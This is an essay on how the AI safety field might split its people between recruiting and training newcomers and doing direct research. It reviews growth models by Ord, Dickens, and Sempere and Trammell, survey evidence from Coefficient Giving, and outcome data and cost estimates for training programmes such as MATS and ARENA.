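The choice depends partly on how good someone is at research compared with recruiting. Suppose Ana can do one unit of research a year or bring in two recruits, while Ben can do 0.4 units or bring in 1.2 recruits. Ana is better at both, but she gains only two recruits for each unit of research she gives up, while Ben gains three. If the field needs one of them to recruit, it should be Ben. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people who are much better at one kind of work should usually do it, and that the balance between the two kinds of work matters most for people who are similarly suited to both.

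Bergal thinks capacity-building suits people with some combination of enterprise, social skill, operational ability and skill in explaining the subject. The first three matter most for running programmes and events, and the last for writing or making videos. 80,000 Hours adds a sincere commitment to reducing AI risk, enough technical knowledge to talk to researchers, a talent for mentoring, and versatility. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group, told it: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

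Research suits people who would rather know one subject deeply than many slightly, and who can keep going when an experiment fails or when they can't yet explain why their idea matters. It also suits people who want to keep their options open. Employers outside AI safety value published research more than experience organising a fellowship, technical jobs usually pay better, and people move from direct work to capacity-building more easily than the other way round. A reader of Bergal's essay proposed that funders reduce the career risk of capacity-building by offering $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to promising founders who try it, fail and can't find another decent job. People who aren't sure can test themselves by running one workshop or mentoring one student before they give up a research post.

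## How do growth models divide labour over time?

Growth models treat the field as a pool of labour that can enlarge itself, and researchers use them to calculate what share should do direct work each year. Because most of the inputs are guesses, the models are more useful for showing which assumptions favour which plan than for setting a schedule.

### Ord's case for building first

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, which was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote about existential risks in general, with AI as his main example, and used no equations.

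One effect, which Ord calls nearsightedness, makes later work more valuable because people see a distant danger less clearly than a close one. He imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Not knowing this would not be her fault, but she would have known more if she had done the work later.

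Four other effects favour working early:

- Course setting: a movement that is heading the wrong way loses less if it finds out sooner.
- Self-improvement: someone who gets a degree at twenty can use it for longer than someone who gets it at fifty. An organisation gains in the same way from becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.
- Growth: Ord thought that an hour spent on movement-building early on could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He expected growth to slow once the movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest, and warned that growing too fast could change its values or make it collapse.
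- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

The first three favour capacity-building in a broad sense. Money, influence and people with general skills also suffer less from nearsightedness, because a movement can direct them at whichever problem turns out to matter. Serial depth is the only one of the four that directly favours early research, and Ord was least certain about it. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

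Ord concluded that people should focus more on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and on specific risks in the decades after that. He thought it quite plausible that doing specific research immediately was less than a tenth as valuable as doing it later, and that labour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to later research, an hour of capacity-building in 2014 could have been worth a hundred hours of research that year. Ord gave no calculation for either figure.

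Ord's conclusion also depended on how much time was left. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

He allowed for some early research, since it could test whether a risk was credible, earn academic respect and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to attract anyone. He counted such research as serving growth or course setting. That is reasonable, but it makes his advice hard to test, because almost any early paper could be justified on those grounds.

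The decade in Ord's plan ended in 2024, so even on his own schedule the balance should be moving towards direct work. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection than it was in 2014, because safety researchers in 2026 can run experiments on advanced AI instead of having to guess what it will look like.

### A minimal model

Ord hoped that others would add quantitative models. The one below is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published result, and it has only three inputs:

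- *g* is the return on capacity-building.
- *d* is yearly attrition.
- *T* is the number of years until a deadline, such as the arrival of an AI system that makes further safety research useless or unnecessary.

If a field has *L* workers and a share *s* of them build capacity, then

- yearly change in *L* = (*g* × *s* − *d*) × *L*
- direct work per year = (1 − *s*) × *L*

The aim is to get as much direct work as possible, in total, before the deadline. To find the best plan, consider one worker when there are τ years left. If that worker does direct work from then on, and might leave at any time at the rate *d*, the expected amount of work is (1 − e^(−*d*τ))/*d* years. Someone who builds capacity instead produces *g* such workers a year. Capacity-building is therefore better as long as *g* times that amount is more than one. The two are equal when

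τ = −ln(1 − *d*/*g*)/*d*

The best plan is for everyone to build capacity until τ years before the deadline, then switch to direct work. If *g* is no larger than *d*, capacity-building is never worthwhile, because a recruit's whole expected career is too short to make up for the work lost in finding them.

The next table assumes 3% attrition. Its last column gives the total direct work that 1,000 people could produce in ten years if recruits needed no training. Without any capacity-building, the 1,000 people would produce about 8,600 worker-years.

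| Return (*g*) | When to switch | With a year of training | Direct work over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.4 years before | 6.4 years before | 10,900 worker-years |
| 50% | 2.1 years before | 3.1 years before | 83,400 worker-years |
| 100% | 1.0 year before | 2.0 years before | 6.1 million worker-years |

A training delay adds roughly its own length to the time recruits take to make up for the lost work, because they start that much later. The field of 1,000 people in the first section had 5% attrition, a return of 0.5 and recruits who started the following year. The formula gives 2.1 years for that field, and the one-year delay brings the total to 3.1, which matches the roughly three years its recruits took. If a field lacks research leads, who take at least three years to develop, it should stop trying to develop more about five years before the deadline, even at a return of 0.5.

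The totals are much less believable than the switching times. At a return of 100%, the field would have about six million workers after nine years, which is impossible. The switching time depends only on the return in the last few years. By then the field would already have recruited the most interested people, so *g* would probably be lower than it is today, and the field should switch earlier than today's return suggests.

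The model also assumes that everyone knows the deadline. At a return of 20%, the ten-year plan begins with 4.6 years of nothing but capacity-building. If the deadline came after four years, the field would have done no direct work, while 1,000 people who had ignored recruitment would have done about 3,800 worker-years.

### When nobody knows the deadline

A simple way to add uncertainty is to give the deadline the same chance *h* of arriving each year, however much time has passed. A worker who does direct work from now on can then expect to do 1/(*h* + *d*) years of it. Capacity-building is better whenever

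*g* > *h* + *d*

With a return of 20%, yearly attrition of 3% and a 5% chance each year that the deadline arrives, each recruit is worth 12.5 years of direct work. One year of capacity-building produces a fifth of a recruit, so it is worth 2.5 years of direct work.

But capacity-building has the same advantage over direct work every year, so the field never has a reason to switch. Each extra year of delay raises the expected amount of direct work, even though a field that delays forever does none. If 1,000 people build capacity for ten years and then switch, they can expect to produce about 41,000 worker-years of direct work. If they wait twenty years, the expected total is about 138,000, although there is a 63% chance that the deadline will arrive before they have done any.

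In an unfinished draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, Sempere (2020) found that his model could run into the same problem. He compares it to Satan's apple, a puzzle in decision theory in which waiting one more year is always better but waiting forever is worst. The philosophers he cites recommend choosing a large finite number and stopping there, which avoids the worst outcome but gives a field no way to choose between twenty years and two hundred.

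The paradox is a defect of the minimal model, so it doesn't justify recruiting forever. The model assumes that recruiting is as easy for a field of a million as for a field of a thousand, and that the millionth researcher adds as much as the first. If the return falls as the field grows, capacity-building stops being the better choice no later than when *g* falls to *h* + *d*, which is 8% in the example.

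Diminishing returns to direct work also remove the paradox. Suppose each doubling of a year's direct work adds the same amount of value, and let *x* be the share of the field that does direct work. Moving 1% of the direct workers into capacity-building for a year costs 1% of that year's direct work. It makes the field larger by *g* × *x* × 1%, and the field stays larger by that proportion until the deadline, which is an expected 1/*h* years away. The cost and the benefit are equal when

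*x* = *h*/*g*

If *h* is larger than *g*, everyone should do direct work. Attrition doesn't appear in the formula because it shrinks the field by the same proportion with or without the extra recruits.

| Yearly chance of the deadline | Direct share at *g* = 20% | At *g* = 50% | At *g* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 40% | 20% |

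This version gives a steady mixture instead of a sudden switch, and a field that expects the deadline sooner does more direct work. But the mixture results partly from the assumption about value, which makes a year without any research infinitely bad. The formula also still lets the field grow without limit at the same return. If recruiting became harder, more people should do direct work than the table shows.

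### Why Dickens's model waited until 2050

Dickens's model for donors, which he adapted to labour in his 2021 exchange with Alex HT, treats uncertainty differently. In it, nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If the field has done enough research when AGI arrives, things go well, and otherwise everyone dies.

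His plan called for only capacity-building until 2050 because he assumed that the field had about 1% of the capacity it would need, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. After 2050, the plan put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

Dickens then changed the program so that researchers stayed in the field, apart from 3% lost each year. In this version, which he wasn't sure he had got right, the best plan still had no research for three decades. It put about 30% of each decade's labour into research from 2050 to 2080, and almost everything into capacity-building for the rest of time.

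The starting point explains much of the result. A field that starts with 1% of the capacity it needs, and whose labour grows by 20% a year, would have about 6% after ten years, 38% after twenty and 237% after thirty. Research in the 2020s would barely change the chance of having done enough, and it would take labour away from growth when growth had the most time to compound.

Under this plan, the field would also have done no research if AGI arrived before 2050, which by assumption has a 50% chance of happening. This can be optimal in the model only because such a small field would probably have failed in most of those cases anyway. Anyone who thinks a modest amount of early research has a fair chance of being enough should reject the plan.

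Several simplifications bias the model in the same direction. It can turn any amount of resources into research at once, so it leaves out serial depth, and a huge workforce in the 2050s can do everything that earlier researchers left undone. The return on capacity-building stays at 20% however large the field gets. The model also sets the division of labour only once a decade, so it can't show a switch in the mid-2040s, which is when the minimal model puts the switch if the deadline is certain to be 2050.

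Dickens designed the objective for money as well. It rewards having resources left over after AGI arrives safely, because donors could then spend them on other good things. Applied to labour, it rewards having a large workforce after the problem is solved, which probably explains why the second plan returns to capacity-building after 2080.

The result is best read as an example of what a very small field should do if it has a high, permanent return and decades to spare. Dickens offered it as a quick reply to a question and called the version he used for labour "super-easy".

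### Sempere's 2020 draft

The models so far leave out money, although recruiters and researchers both need it. Sempere's draft includes a movement's money and its members, and each member does direct work, recruits or earns to give. Two equations describe how the totals change:

- yearly change in money = investment returns − direct spending − recruitment spending + donations from members who earn to give
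- yearly change in members = recruits − members who leave or die

In his examples, the number of recruits depends on the money spent on recruitment and the number of recruiters as follows:

recruits = ease of recruiting × (recruitment spending × recruiters)^0.22

In Sempere's model, doubling both the money and the recruiters produces only 36% more recruits. Sempere included these diminishing returns because, if recruiting continued to take few resources compared with what members contribute, the best plan would be an almost instant loop in which the movement "takes over the world".

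Direct work also combines money and labour, and a number η sets how quickly more of it loses value. When η is 0, a movement gets the same value from each extra unit. When η is 1, doubling the amount of direct work halves the value of the next unit. Sempere worked through two examples with a 6% return on money, 3% yearly wage growth and a discount rate of 0.5%. He also assumed that recruiting gets 1% easier every year. The long-run growth rates on the best path are:

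| Yearly growth | η = 1.1 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.96% | 2.96% |
| Recruitment spending | 5.96% | 5.96% |
| Direct spending | 5.14% | 5.94% |
| Share of members doing direct work | −0.82% | −0.02% |

Recruitment spending grows faster than direct spending, so it eventually makes up almost the whole budget. The share of members who do direct work falls towards zero. Sempere calls this a "quasi-Ponzi" result because it resembles a scheme in which most participants only bring in other people or money. The number of direct workers still rises by about 2.1% a year when η is 1.1, because the movement grows faster than their share of it shrinks.

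The share also falls very slowly, halving about every 84 years at −0.82% a year and roughly every 3,500 years at −0.02%. Sempere simulated periods of up to 10,000 years and suggested that a movement on this path should compare itself with Christianity or Confucianism.

In a simulation that began with $10 billion and 100,000 members, almost everyone started by earning to give, because money grew faster than wages. In the long run, about a tenth of members worked on movement-building, which received most of the spending. That share of members is much smaller than the Ponzi comparison might suggest, because most of the others were earning money.

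The movement grows forever in Sempere's model because he assumed that wages keep rising and recruiting keeps getting easier. If both trends stopped, his formula would give no long-run growth in membership. He also left out existential risk, an omission that matters more for AI safety than anything in the table, and said that including it might justify less patience.

### The 2021 model of a movement that stops growing

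A year later, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Nuño Sempere and Philip Trammell, 2021) reached different results. In the draft, enough money could make up for a shortage of recruiters, but the later model makes money a poorer substitute for people. An intermediate version of Sempere's program, *Added constant Elasticity code*, gives an idea of how much difference this makes. It starts 10,000 members with $10 trillion, or a billion dollars each, which a note beside the figure describes as the amount needed to afford movement-building.

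The 2021 model has these inputs:

- *r* is the return on money.
- *d* is attrition.
- γ is the yearly growth in what a worker can produce.
- η again sets how quickly extra direct work loses value.
- δ is the discount rate. It combines any preference for the present over the future with the yearly risk that the movement loses its money, drifts from its values or ends in an existential catastrophe.

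The movement's money grows at the rate *r*, minus what it spends on direct work and recruitment. Its labour shrinks at the rate *d* and grows through recruitment, which uses both labour and money. Sempere and Trammell solved the version in which members can also earn to give and the movement can hire outsiders for every point in time. When neither is possible, they could solve the model only for the distant future.

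Their main results apply to a movement that is "patient", which means that

δ < *r* − γη

This condition can be rearranged as (*r* − δ)/η > γ. In standard economic models, the left side is the rate at which spending grows when someone saves and spends optimally. A patient movement's spending therefore grows faster than the productivity of labour, and money becomes increasingly plentiful relative to people. With the draft's values of 6% for *r*, 3% for γ and 1.1 for η, a movement is patient if its discount rate, δ, is below 2.7%.

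In a patient movement, membership eventually levels off, as do the shares of labour that go to direct work and movement-building, so both kinds of work continue. In the draft, by contrast, membership grew forever and the share doing direct work shrank towards zero.

Sempere explained why in a comment under *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. The number of people who leave a movement rises in proportion to its size, but the number of recruits may rise much more slowly, even with unlimited money. In a simplified example, a movement of *L* people in which everyone recruits gains ln(*L*) recruits a year. If 5% leave each year, a movement of 50 gains about 3.9 people and loses 2.5, while one of 200 gains 5.3 and loses 10. The size settles at about 90, where gains and losses are both about 4.5.

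The result depends on how recruitment works. If recruits increase with the square root of labour times money, a rich enough movement can always recruit more people than it loses and keep growing. Sempere thought his assumption reasonable for large movements but said that case studies could overturn it. The earlier example of AI safety mentors has no ceiling either, since each mentor trains four people a year however many mentors there are. AI safety would level off only if good trainees, research problems or jobs became harder to find as it grew. With a few thousand people at most, it may not be near that point.

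Unlike labour, spending eventually goes almost entirely to either direct work or movement-building. Spending on both keeps growing, but at different rates except by coincidence, so one comes to take up nearly the whole budget. It is whichever lets money replace scarce labour more efficiently. If that is movement-building, the movement ends up in what Sempere and Trammell call a "Ponzi-esque" state, though a constant share of its members still do direct work.

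"Eventually" can again mean centuries. If two budgets start out equal and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 4%, the faster-growing one has 72% of the total after a hundred years and reaches 99% only after about 480. The result is therefore little help in deciding how to divide next year's grants.

The model's implications for earning to give may apply sooner. In the model, the members of a patient movement that can hire outsiders should eventually all do direct work or movement-building. Trammell had argued in March 2020 that the ratio of money to people would rise and fall, so earning to give was still highly valuable for those willing to invest until money was scarce again. He concluded from the model that this argument was wrong. Both authors accept that earning to give can make sense early on, or for members who earn far more than they could contribute in other ways.

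The model doesn't show that this is why effective altruism had so much money in 2021. One commenter thought a long rise in share prices and the cryptocurrency boom were more likely causes.

### Money that leaves and risks that work can reduce

Dickens liked the set-up but objected that in the model people leave the movement and money doesn't, when in fact donors and nonprofits drift away too. He guessed that if money and labour shrank at the same rate, both would level off and some members should always earn to give. He said this was intuition and that he didn't have the mathematics to derive it.

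Trammell replied that losses of this kind reduce *r*. The results would still hold for a patient movement, but fewer movements would count as patient. This seems mathematically right, and the reduction can be large. If institutions hold the money and lose 0.5% of it a year, *r* falls from 6% to 5.5%, and the discount rate below which a movement counts as patient falls from 2.7% to 2.2%. If individuals hold it and drift away at 10% a year, *r* becomes −4%, and no movement with a positive discount rate is patient. So the model's advice may suit a foundation but not a movement whose members hold the money themselves.

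Dickens also noted that movements can recruit rich donors as well as workers. Trammell thought this would strengthen the case against earning to give, because it would make money even easier to get.

Another suggestion was that successful direct work attracts members. Trammell agreed that this might be important but wasn't sure how to model it realistically. As a shortcut, Todd proposed choosing the activities that bring in the most people and calling them movement-building, even if they look like direct work. This works when an activity's recruitment benefit is much larger or much smaller than its direct benefit, but it works badly for a researcher who produces both good papers and good students.

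The treatment of existential risk is a bigger problem for applying the model to AI safety. The yearly chance of catastrophe is part of δ, so a 3% chance would by itself make a movement impatient under the draft's values, and the main results would no longer follow. The model also gives the movement no way to reduce that chance, as Sempere and Trammell acknowledge, though reducing it is the purpose of AI safety research. A year of direct work that permanently lowers the risk helps in every later year and makes it more likely that future recruits will live to do their work. The model leaves out both benefits, so it undervalues early direct work on AI.

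It omits research that makes later work more productive too. That omission could favour either side, because such research could give later researchers better methods or later recruiters better ways to train people.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (October 2022) models spending on AI safety specifically and concludes that "we should probably be spending more now". This differs in emphasis from Dickens's results for money, in which the best spending rate never went above 5% a year, even if AGI was likely within a decade. Spending faster doesn't have to mean less capacity-building, because the extra money could pay either researchers or the mentors and organisers who will train more of them.

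## How well do recruitment and training programmes work?

The growth models rely on a guessed figure for the return on capacity-building. Better evidence could come from surveys that ask people in the field what led them there, and from training programmes' follow-ups with their trainees. Both confirm that many people who now work on AI safety went through a programme, but it is much harder to find out how many of them would be doing something else without it.

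### Coefficient Giving's surveys

In autumn 2020, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to learn which community-building efforts had drawn them in and helped them have more impact. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and paid each of the 217 who replied $200 for about three hours of their time.

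According to Rose's notes on the method, well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, so the sample was not random. The rule of thumb was that an adviser would rather see their second-favourite organisation lose a one-off $150,000 donation than see the person barred from the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, so they may have been more likely to think of people those organisations had helped.

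Respondents gave 60–70% of the credit to organisations, 20–30% to books and other writing, and 10–20% to local groups and discussion platforms. When another question also let them credit conversations with particular people, those people got about 30% of the credit and the organisations' share fell to about 40%. Although the questions differed, the results suggest that a programme's apparent influence depends a good deal on what else respondents can choose.

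University groups earned 65–75% of the credit that went to groups of all kinds. Four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, earned 40–55%. The result therefore mostly reflects a few old groups at very selective universities and is a poor guide to what a new group elsewhere would achieve.

Many of the results also weight respondents by the expected value of their careers, as judged by advisers. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far higher. Rose found that leaving out roughly the lowest-weighted 30% of respondents hardly changed the main results, but this check can't show how much those results depend on the few respondents with the highest weights.

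The 2023 survey was similar. Its results cover 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some people early in their careers. Respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their career, without a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came first, with 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%) and the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx with 38 (12%). The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays introduced many people to AI risk, got 37 mentions.

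Only six survey respondents named MATS as an influence. MATS started in the winter of 2021–22, and the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so the count is weak evidence of its effect today.

It is easy to read too much into the 60% figure, because a programme can help someone a lot even if they were already heading into the field. If all 329 people had named four influences, university groups would have received 6% of the 1,316 mentions. The respondents also knew that a funder of these programmes was asking, and the team had found some of them through organisations that do capacity-building. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

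Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to anyone in effective altruism and reached about ten times as many people as Open Philanthropy's survey that year. When asked what had most helped them to have a positive impact, 39% of respondents chose personal contacts, 37% the 80,000 Hours website and 26% effective altruism groups. This suggests that the high ranking of 80,000 Hours and the groups in Open Philanthropy's survey wasn't due only to whom Open Philanthropy invited.

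### What trainees did afterwards

MATS publishes more about its trainees than most programmes do. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) or in the related field of AI control. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and about 1% were working on making AI more capable.

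The 78% figure covers only alumni who replied to the survey. If the 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. The true share working on alignment could be as low as 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, or as high as 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni working on alignment were probably more likely to reply, which would make 78% too high.

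Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, says that 10% of the people who took part before 2025 have founded safety organisations or teams. The 80% whom MATS counts as working on AI safety do several kinds of work. MATS reported that, of 36 people who stayed on after the winter 2023–24 programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD, 17% had not found employment and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. This may help explain why programmes count so many more people in AI safety than McAleese found on the staff of specialist organisations.

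ARENA runs a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research. The May and June 2026 course had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. On average, they rated their own skill in testing language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 afterwards, with smaller gains in other subjects. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety to go to, but ARENA says all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending.

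An earlier ARENA course produced similar numbers. Four of its 33 participants moved straight into safety roles, 24 were looking for one, and two decided against the field. ARENA argues that this is good value because it pays for travel and accommodation but not stipends. That depends mostly on what the 24 went on to do, which a survey on the last day of a course can't measure.

The evidence for other programmes is thinner. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), using AI to find their published results and then checking each figure herself. She found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims and only one gave a full cost per outcome. The highest placement rate she quotes, 90% at the London programme LASR Labs, appears only in recruitment posts.

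BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. The totals 80,000 Hours gives for BlueDot imply a rate of about 14%. Both figures could be correct if they cover different people and jobs, but at most one can be the programme's success rate.

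SPAR, which pairs part-time researchers with mentors online, is part of Kairos. According to Thomas-Walters, Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and is the only one of the 17 to have paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. Thomas-Walters concludes that the best-funded programmes tend to share the fewest details. Kidd replied that the Camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS several times in depth without publishing the results. Those investigations may reassure Coefficient Giving, but other donors and applicants can't use unpublished results.

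The best evidence on university groups is still the two surveys, plus individual stories. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says students in Harvard's AI safety group kept encouraging him to apply for things. He thinks this made him much more likely to take the training course that led to his first research internship. Such stories show that a group can matter, but the funder that tells them selected people who went on to do well.

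### Would they have joined anyway?

Some programmes ask trainees what they would have done otherwise. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% might have done it with one, and 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. People could choose several answers. The question covered only that winter, and someone who would have spent it at a technology company might still have joined the field a year later.

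Of the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, the programme could be responsible for between about a sixth and over half of the publications, depending on how many people chose each answer. Only 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

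In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most significant finding, because people that keen are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research. But it is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because some may be willing to work unpaid to get a mentor they could not find outside MATS, in which case the programme helps them a great deal. The finding does suggest that MATS could have attracted some of its trainees for less money.

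ARENA's participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, so the course saved them about a month. That assumes they would have finished, and TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* suggests that many would not have. TARA teaches ARENA's curriculum in weekly Saturday sessions. Its participants put their average chance of completing it alone at 42%, and nine of the 19 who answered put theirs at 30% or lower. One ARENA participant similarly said the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

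Self-reports like these have problems that a larger sample would not fix. The people who answer are mostly those who stayed. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories", because the survey missed people who started towards longtermist work and gave up, or whom the community put off entirely. If a student group attracted five future researchers and drove away ten others who would have made good ones, a survey of working researchers would include the five who credit the group but miss the ten who left.

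In a Rethink Priorities survey, 13% of respondents said personal contacts had hurt their involvement in effective altruism, and 10% said the same of 80,000 Hours. Most chose none of the listed factors. However, the survey covered only people who were still close enough to the movement to fill it in.

People probably also remember programmes as more influential than they were, because a retreat or a phone call makes a better turning point in a story than two years of gradually reading more about AI. Adam Kaufman, the Redwood researcher who met Buck Shlegeris at a student retreat, thinks one conversation in a hot tub there probably got him his job. He may be right, but he can't observe what would have happened if they had met six months later.

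Shah's warning about shared credit applies here too. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, lists a Harry Potter story that led him to effective altruism at 14, a summer camp, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours, three internships and a mentor at Anthropic. A survey about only one of these would miss the part the others played.

The hardest problem in measuring these programmes' effect is that they select people with ability and an existing interest in AI safety, who are the most likely to enter the field anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, has said that people take it because they are already interested, so nobody will ever know which steps they took because of the course. The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp includes the same warning about the Camp's results.

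### Comparing trainees with applicants who just missed out

A programme could learn more by following the applicants it rejected. The cleanest method is a randomised trial. A programme with 100 places and 200 applicants it would be happy to take could draw lots, wait two years, and compare how many people in each group work on AI safety. The groups would differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference later would be due to the programme.

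Thomas-Walters proposes regression discontinuity, a method that can be used on past cohorts. It relies on programmes scoring applicants and admitting those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably almost equally good, so if their careers differ sharply, admission is the likely reason. Her main measure would be whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Researchers could usually find this on public profiles, without relying on survey responses.

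Some evidence supports the idea that people near the cut-off are similar. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, and rated them again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average. MATS's application data also only weakly predicted its mentors' later ratings.

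None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison of this kind, or any other evaluation with a comparison group. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes over time in people who attended EAGx conferences and people who didn't. Outside the movement, researchers have used cut-offs to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing its impact assessment and aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

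The small size of most programmes is a serious obstacle to measuring their effects. If 60% of admitted applicants near the cut-off later worked in AI safety, compared with 45% of those just below it, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so the programme might have raised the share by as much as 33 points or slightly lowered it. With 400 in each group, the range would narrow to between 8 and 22 points. LASR takes at most 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so to reach groups of that size they would have to pool their data with other programmes for several years.

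Kidd also objects to a randomised trial because he thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort counts, and because the outcomes that matter most take six to 18 months to appear. He adds that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own trainees and might leave if a lottery chose for them. These are fair reasons not to draw lots for places with the most sought-after mentors, but they aren't reasons to avoid studying past applicants, which, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, wouldn't affect who gets in. Such a study would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. It would be more convincing if outsiders chose the measures in advance, because a programme could otherwise analyse the data privately and publish the results only if they were favourable.

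Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good raised a different problem. In a class of 15, the three best participants may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and those three were well above the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be true. A study of applicants near the cut-off would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, which is often the decision at hand, but it wouldn't show whether the programme as a whole is worthwhile.

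Even a perfect trial could overstate the gain to the field. Suppose 200 equally good applicants want 100 jobs. Without a programme, half of them get one. A programme then admits 100 of them and gives them a better CV and a reference. Employers hire 60 of the trainees and 40 of the others. In the trial, the programme would appear to raise people's chances of being hired by 20 percentage points, but the field has 100 workers either way.

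References and CVs are a large part of what trainees say they get from these programmes. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, the 123 replies included 32 mentions of greater skill, 30 of a stronger CV, 24 of professional connections and 21 of a reference from a mentor. Skill makes a researcher more useful wherever they work, while a reference mainly helps them win a job that someone else wanted, though it also saves the employer time and may lead to a better choice. To find out how often trainees displace somebody equally good, evaluators would have to ask employers who they would have hired instead. 80,000 Hours has come closest to doing this, reporting 15 cases in which it found a candidate the employer had not been considering.

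### The cost of an additional researcher-year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, tried to put programmes on a common scale. It published one model for programmes aimed at students and another for those aimed at professionals. The second model covered a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and a prize competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The Center compared these with paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year, or a PhD student to do so for five years.

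Comparisons like this need an assumption about how much a short event changes what people work on afterwards. A hypothetical social event might cost $10,000 and attract 200 researchers. If it adds 1% of a year's safety research for each of them, it produces two researcher-years at $5,000 each, which is far cheaper than hiring anyone. If it adds a tenth as much, each researcher-year costs $50,000. Nobody can measure a 1% change in a person's research, so the result depends mostly on the assumption. The Center published its code, so readers can at least enter their own numbers.

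A longer programme such as MATS has a more visible effect, so the calculation is less fragile. It needs four inputs:

- Cost: while raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional trainee at $40,800. He had put it at $35,000 for summer 2025.
- Placement: 80% of trainees go on to work in AI safety.
- Length of career: if 5% leave each year, a recruit does about eight years of work in the first ten.
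- Counterfactual share: this is *c* in the earlier inequality, the share of recruits who would not have joined anyway. Nobody knows it, so the table tries three values.

At a counterfactual share of 10%, each trainee adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.64 researcher-years, and dividing $40,800 by that gives about $64,000 per researcher-year. The last column shows the result if each recruit takes a job that someone 90% as good would otherwise have done, and the other person then leaves the field.

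| Counterfactual share | Researcher-years added per trainee | Cost of each | Cost if the job would have been filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | $64,000 | $638,000 |
| 25% | 1.6 | $26,000 | $255,000 |
| 50% | 3.2 | $13,000 | $128,000 |

The cost changes fivefold between the top and bottom rows and tenfold between the last two columns, so whether the field has room for another researcher matters even more than whether the trainee would have joined anyway. Programmes have published almost nothing on whether the field has room.

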